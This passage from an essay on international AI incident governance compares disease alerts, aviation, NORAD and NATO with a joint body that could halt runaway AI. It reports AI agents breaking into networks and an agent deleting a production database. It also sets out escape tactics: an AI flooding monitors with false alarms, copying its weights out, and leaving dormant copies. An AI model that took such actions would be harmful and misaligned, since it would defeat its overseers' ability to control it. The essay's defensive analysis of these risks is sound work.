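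Disease alerts resemble AI incident reports most closely, because the country with the bad news usually has it first. Under the International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, a state has 48 hours to assess a worrying event. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
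- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

The incident channel between the United States and China has no published test of this kind. A state could apply a similar test to AI without proving that people had lost control. If X's staff could not stop their system for an hour, that would be unusual and probably serious, so X would have to report it even if nothing had left the building.

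Countries may be reluctant to report an event even when the rules clearly define what to report. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported a new variant of the Covid virus, later called Omicron. Within days, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa, although the variant had already reached Europe. This gives health ministers a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting next time.

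The regulations partly compensate by letting the WHO act on unofficial reports. It learned of the outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 from a notice on a local health commission's website and from an informal disease-tracking service, and then asked the Chinese authorities for information. A joint AI body could have the same right to ask a government about a rumour and expect an answer within a day. It still could not force the government to answer fully. Many governments complained about how little China shared in the weeks after the WHO's request.

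### Whether AI meets the same conditions

States cooperate on air safety partly because every airline suffers when passengers are afraid to fly, and nobody gains from a rival's crash. Even so, the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO until 1970. X and Y share an interest in keeping AI under human control, but each also wants to get ahead of the other. Their interests therefore overlap much more on issuing warnings than on giving orders.

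AI technology is less stable than aviation technology. The first 737 flew in 1967, and Boeing still builds a version of it. Regulators have had time to learn how the aircraft fails, write rules, and spread them to countries that score badly in audits. A thirteen-year wait for a better collision-avoidance device was tolerable because aircraft behaved much the same in 2015 as in 2002. If an AI rule took that long, the developer might have retired the model that prompted it long before the rule took effect.

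AI comes closest to meeting the condition that failures be small. ICAO counted 85 airline accidents in 2025, and investigators could learn from the 81 in which nobody died. The AI break-ins of 2026 offered similar opportunities to learn and did little harm. Investigators learn more from aviation failures, however, because states have agreed on how to study them. The state where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the states where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and where its operator is based, may take part. The purpose is to prevent the next accident, not to assign blame. Under the same rules for AI, if X's agent broke into a hospital in Y, Y would lead the inquiry and X's engineers would have to help.

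Even in aviation, the system is far from complete. In ICAO's audits, states score worst on accident investigation, at 56%. Investigators finished only 63% of reports on time for accidents between 2019 and 2023, according to figures from the airline association IATA in UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. Definitions also vary, and for roughly the same number of flights in 2025, IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents while ICAO counted 85. Anyone comparing AI incident rates between two countries would first have to check that both were counting the same things.

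People also learn less from small failures of AI than from small failures of aircraft. The near miss over Japan involved the same devices and the same conflict of orders as the later Überlingen collision, which a quicker rule change could have prevented. If people catch and stop one AI agent, they may still learn little about a later one that is capable enough to avoid being caught.

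## Whether a joint body could decide and act in time

Suppose the inspectors have all the access they asked for, and one night a monitor at State X's data centre sounds an alarm. Several things have to happen before the AI stops:

1. *Confirm*: somebody checks that the alarm reflects a real event and not a faulty sensor.
2. *Attribute*: investigators work out which system is responsible, and whether a person told it to act.
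3. *Decide*: people with the authority to respond choose what to do.
4. *Order*: they get a genuine instruction to someone who can carry it out.
5. *Carry out*: that person stops the chips and makes sure they have stopped.

The response succeeds only if

detection + confirmation + attribution + decision + order and execution < time until the harm is done

Response time is counted from the start of the incident, so slow detection leaves less time to decide. The table gives a fast and a slow time for each step. Most of these times are guesses, but two of the slow ones have some basis. The week for attribution comes from a crisis exercise, and the day for a decision is roughly how long NATO took in September 2001.

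| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A few seconds | 12 hours |
| Confirm | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Attribute | 1 hour | 7 days |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Order and carry out | 5 minutes | 6 hours |
| Total | About 2¼ hours | A little over 9 days |

Recent incidents range from much faster than this to much slower. The coding agent that wiped a company's production database probably needed only seconds, since a single command can do it, so even the quick response would have come too late. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was active for about four and a half days, long enough for the quick response but not the slow one. It averaged about 163 actions an hour, so a twelve-hour debate would have given it time for nearly 2,000 more. One of Claude's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, and faster decisions would have made no difference.

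### Who did it

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the crisis exercise at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. About a week later in game time, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

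The organisers scripted that week, so it doesn't measure how long real attribution takes. The disagreement is better evidence because it came from the participants. Many of them also thought the agents had by then spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted a detailed plan before any such crisis, along with faster analysis and sturdier infrastructure.

A joint body could save time by responding to an incident before working out who or what caused it. If the alarm comes from State X's data centre, X's staff can pause the chips there without knowing whether the cause is a fault, a thief or the AI. The body needs to establish the cause first only when the response would hurt someone who might be innocent, as a counterattack would. Responding before the cause is known is harder when the first sign is an intruder in State Y's hospital networks, because nobody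 knows which data centre to pause.

### One real alarm in 366

Suppose a joint body monitors 1,000 clusters of chips, and each cluster has a 0.1% chance of producing a false alarm a day. The body will receive about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If the monitors also catch one real event a year, only about one alarm in 366 will be real.

That rate is also far better than anyone has shown with a single sensor. The power monitor that Kimpson tested raised a false alarm after 8.8 hours on one chip, and State X has 100,000 chips.

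A second check helps a great deal. Suppose the second check and a third each confirm 99% of real events and 5% of false alarms, independently of each other.

| | False alarms left per year | Real events left per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 365 | 1 | 1 in 366 |
| After the second check | 18 | 0.99 | 1 in 19 |
| After the third check | 0.9 | 0.98 | About 1 in 2 |

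An alarm that is almost certainly false at first has an even chance of being real if it passes two extra checks, which together miss only 2% of real events. But the checks take time, and they improve the odds this much only if they are independent. If half the false alarms that passed the second check also passed the third for the same reason, such as a shared software fault, only about one in ten of the alarms that passed both would be real.

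In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada, and appeared on screens as a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the data coming directly from satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

Checking is harder when alarms arrive together. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's report of an American missile launch was false. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that he had one alarm to weigh and time to doubt it, whereas an officer using a modern AI system might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once. Staff at a joint body would more often face false alarms one after another, and after a few hundred they might stop checking properly. An AI trying to escape, or a state that wanted to hide something,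 could exploit this by setting off alarms until staff ignored them.

### Small responses first

False alarms would be much less disruptive if the first response were small. If every alarm stopped only the cluster concerned for one hour, the pauses would take up about 0.004% of the clusters' total running time, and each owner would face a false pause about once in 2.7 years per cluster. If every alarm stopped all 1,000 clusters for a day, the clusters would be idle at least half the time.

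A joint body could respond in stages. The first alarm would automatically pause one cluster. If a second check confirmed the alarm, X would cut the cluster off from outside networks, which would happen about 19 times a year across all 1,000 clusters. Governments would consider a long halt only if a third check also confirmed it, which would happen about twice a year. On average, one of those two alarms would be real.

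Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes something similar but bases the response on the cause as well as the severity. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset. For an AI that deliberately works against its operators, he recommends that people authorise measures one after another, starting with closer monitoring and isolation, then shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power, and finally shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity.

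An accident and a deliberate escape may look the same for the first few hours. Gruetzemacher intentionally leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that the response should still work when both are poor. That is plausible for an hour's pause, but much less so for cutting off a country's electricity, which could kill a great many people, when even three good checks leave the odds at about one in two.

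### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military made plans to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to an intelligence report circulating within the military, the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

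According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a summary of CNN's story, armed personnel were preparing to board a Chinese ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials took a closer look at the report behind the operation. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The military then called off the operation. The account rests on four anonymous sources.

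The analyst had used AI twice. First, the analyst gave intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest to a chatbot, which combined public sources with classified intercepts to reach its conclusion. The analyst then had AI rewrite the findings in the standard format of an official intelligence report, which commanders are used to treating as reliable. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not yet answered AFP when the agency's story, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), appeared in The Straits Times.

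One of the sources said the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement, and nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology industry is too busy imagining a rogue AI to notice a real danger involving people who use AI. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, sees the incident as a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. This fits what CNN reported, though the public account doesn't include what the analyst thought or how officials first became suspicious. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says there were always bad intelligence officers, but AI makes it easier for them to feel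 confident and harder for them to see where the data came from.

People planned the operation, were in charge of it throughout, and stopped it. An inspector could truthfully have certified that it was under human control while the boarding party was getting ready. Members of a joint body could likewise follow every agreed procedure and vote unanimously on the basis of one false report.

One easy precaution would be to require every alert to state whether AI had helped to produce it, and to have someone check the original evidence without using the same AI. In this case somebody did check, but only at the last moment. If the decision had been due in ten minutes, as in the quick column of the table, the check might have come too late. A joint body can therefore respond quickly with measures that are easy to undo, but it needs time to check the evidence before it does anything more drastic.

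### Joint commands that exist

NORAD comes closest to a joint command that can act within minutes. The United States and Canada have run it together since the late 1950s. An American general normally commands it, with a Canadian deputy, and the commander answers to both governments. Officers of both countries work in the same chain of command, so a Canadian may be in charge of the operations centre when an alarm comes in.

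In February 2023 NORAD tracked an unidentified object from Alaska into the Canadian territory of Yukon. The next day an American fighter under NORAD's control shot it down over Canadian soil, with the approval of both President Biden and Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. The two governments had taken less than a day to agree. Searchers never recovered the object, which may have been a hobbyist's balloon.

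Even allies as close as the United States and Canada make some defence decisions separately. NORAD warns both governments of a missile attack, but only the American president can order nuclear retaliation. Canada declined to take part in American missile defence in 2005, so Canadian officers may help detect an incoming missile, but a purely American command would decide whether to shoot it down. NORAD has also had to wait for political approval. When the United States asked Canada to raise the alert level of its NORAD forces during the Cuban missile crisis, the Canadian government took two days to agree formally, although its defence minister had quietly put the forces on alert in the meantime.

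NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, without voting. On 12 September 2001, a day after the attacks on New York and Washington, NATO's council agreed to treat them as an attack on every member if they had been directed from abroad. The council confirmed that they had been on 2 October, twenty days later, after American officials had presented their evidence. Even then, the treaty left each member to take whatever action it thought necessary.

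NATO members have put fighters on standby under its supreme commander, and the pilots take off within minutes when an unknown aircraft approaches, without waiting for NATO's council to decide. However, each government still decides whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner in its own airspace. Members delegated the tasks they expected to be routine and kept the decisions that might kill their own citizens. Shutting down State X's data centre would kill nobody directly, but X might consider it equally serious.

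### A key or a veto

Some nuclear weapons have needed the consent of two countries before they could be used. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer had to turn one key to launch a missile, and an American officer had to turn another to arm its warhead. Similarly, allied pilots would drop some of the American nuclear bombs now at European bases, but the United States keeps the codes that unlock them.

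A dual-key system for launching missiles is safe when the two countries disagree or cannot reach each other, because the missile is not launched. An AI system, however, is already running when someone raises an alarm. If both countries must agree to stop it, either can keep it running by refusing. The MIRI draft treaty requires each power's consent to start a training run and also lets each power veto halting one.

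States could get the safety of the missile key by requiring both keys to keep the system on. State X's data centre might need a fresh signature from X and from Y every day, and would stop if either was missing. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of responding correctly in an emergency, and a 5% chance each year of stopping a harmless system, whether by mistake or on purpose. If the states act independently, the two rules compare as follows:

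| | Real emergency: chance of a halt | Harmless system: yearly chance of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Both states must agree to stop | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either state can stop it | 99% | About 10% |

The second rule is much safer, but it would give Y the power to switch off its rival's most valuable technology. Y might use that power to catch up, and 5% is probably too low in a race. X would want the same power over Y's data centres, and each might then hold back from using it, honestly or dishonestly, for fear of retaliation.

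A treaty could compromise by letting either state order a 24-hour pause up to four times a year and requiring both to agree to anything longer. Even if Y misused all four pauses, X would lose only about 1% of the year. Each pause would give the body a day to carry out its second and third checks, although attribution could take longer.

### Whose threshold applies

Allies can disagree about when to act even if they share equipment and intelligence. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) argues that NATO has made its members' autonomous weapons work together without settling whose rules they follow. One ally might require a person to authorise every strike, while another allows strikes within a pre-approved area. If the two link their systems, a weapon could act on the more permissive rule before anyone from the stricter country knew.

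National policies on autonomous weapons differ. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal weapons entirely outside human control, while American policy permits autonomous weapons subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Oktenli notes that relying on the commander does not solve the problem, because such systems are meant to act faster than a commander can. It would also be unclear afterwards whether responsibility lay with the state that owned the weapon, the state whose sensors had found the target, or the commander who had set up the network.

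Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would apply the strictest threshold and record which one it had used, and disagreements would be rehearsed in exercises. Applying the strictest threshold is a good rule for weapons, where the cautious choice is usually not to fire. For an AI that may be out of control, the cautious choice is to halt it, so the system would follow whichever state was quickest to call a halt.

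Suppose state X would stop a system only if it were 90% sure of a real emergency, and state Y would stop it at 20%. An alarm that has passed three checks has roughly a 50% chance of being real, so Y would stop the system and X would not, even though they agreed about the evidence. Oktenli's rule would side with Y, and in practice either state could stop the system. X might refuse that rule for a long shutdown, but declaring the thresholds would at least reveal the disagreement before an emergency.

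### Guarding the switch

A joint body that could halt AI everywhere would be a target. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, examines a related danger in armed forces. Soldiers mostly obey, but in rare cases they question or delay an order, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. If machines replace them, a corrupt order from the top could spread through the whole force. A hacker, an officer planning a coup or a misaligned AI would then need to capture only a few points of control.

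Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from the handling of nuclear weapons:

- *Integrity of command* means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic signatures help with this.
- *Containment* means that whoever captures one part of the network controls only that part.
- *Soundness of command* means that someone checks the orders themselves, for example by requiring a second person's approval or letting subordinates refuse illegal ones.

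He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist soundness, which limits it.

The same safeguards would suit a shutdown system, with some changes. To ensure integrity, the system would have to prevent an AI from blocking a genuine halt order as well as from forging one. If the communication line failed, the data centre could pause automatically. Containment favours a separate switch for each site over one global switch. Separate switches would take longer to use, but a hacker who captured one could stop only one data centre. Soundness is the difficult safeguard, because each additional approval makes both abuse and a timely halt less likely. A short pause needs fewer approvals than a missile launch, because people can undo it.

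X's own staff would be part of the soundness check, because they would receive the order and could refuse it if it was plainly false. A treaty that replaced them with a remote switch would save a few minutes but remove the last people who might notice a mistake.

### When the weights have already left

A shutdown order stops only the computers that receive it. Somebody could copy a model with a trillion 16-bit weights in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary for a data centre. Even the quick response, which takes a little over two hours, would come too late. Over the restricted line of 400 kilobytes a second described earlier, the copy would take 58 days, and the slow response would be in time. States may therefore gain more by slowing the copying than by speeding up their decisions.

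Shutting down the original site is still worthwhile after a copy of the model has left. If one copy runs on 16 chips, X's 100,000 chips can run 6,250 copies at once, while a thief with 160 chips can run ten. The thief would need about six months for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which X's data centre could finish in seven hours. A shutdown would therefore remove most of the capacity for building a successor, but not the ability to gain more chips by breaking into other computers.

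Gruetzemacher warns that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when people relax their countermeasures, so he wants responders to eliminate the threat before they restore service. That may be hard to do. If there were 20 hidden copies and searchers had a 95% chance of finding each, they would have only a 36% chance of finding them all. They also wouldn't know how many copies there had been, so they couldn't tell whether they had found every one.

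At this stage a joint body could do things that no national government can. It could ask cloud companies in every member state to search for the stolen weights at the same time, though a thief could disguise the weights by changing a few numbers. It could also tell governments which accounts and addresses the AI was using. Neither task requires the power to give orders, so an incident channel with enough technical staff might be able to do both.

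If the search failed, the remaining options would be much more destructive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three: a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools sent against the rogue AI. In principle, one country could take such measures alone and at short notice. If it did so on a false alarm, it could do more damage than most of the AI incidents it feared, which is a reason for states to consult even if they never create a joint command.

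### Agreeing in advance

States could save much of the time in the table by agreeing beforehand who may order a pause, on what evidence and for how long. Stock exchanges already set such rules in advance. American exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, without first holding a meeting. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a paper from the US National Defense University, argues that as systems become more autonomous, human judgement has less influence at the moment of action and more when people design the system and set its limits. The paper recommends compulsory human checkpoints at points of escalation, with records that others can audit. A joint body could apply this by letting the first pause happen automatically and requiring people to approve each step beyond it.

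The power to halt systems could be abused. Whoever writes the trigger decides whose systems will stop, and a rival that knew the trigger could set it off deliberately. Y might feed false readings to the monitors at X's data centre the week before X planned to finish a new model. A government might also use an emergency power against a company it disliked, or keep a halt in force after the emergency had ended. Wasinger and Yang's national plan addresses some of these risks with narrow orders, automatic expiry and court review, but a joint body would have no court that both X and Y trusted.

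These risks grow with the length and scope of the halt. A stock exchange can accept a crude trigger because trading resumes in 15 minutes. States could likewise authorise a duty officer in advance to pause one data centre for an hour, or perhaps a day, and could publish every use of that power. For a halt of several months, they would have to keep the slower procedure and accept that it might fail in a fast emergency.

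X could still disobey, because the officer would have only formal authority and X's police would control the building. But sensors on the power supply would show within seconds whether the chips had gone idle, so the other governments would learn of a refusal while they were still discussing the alarm.
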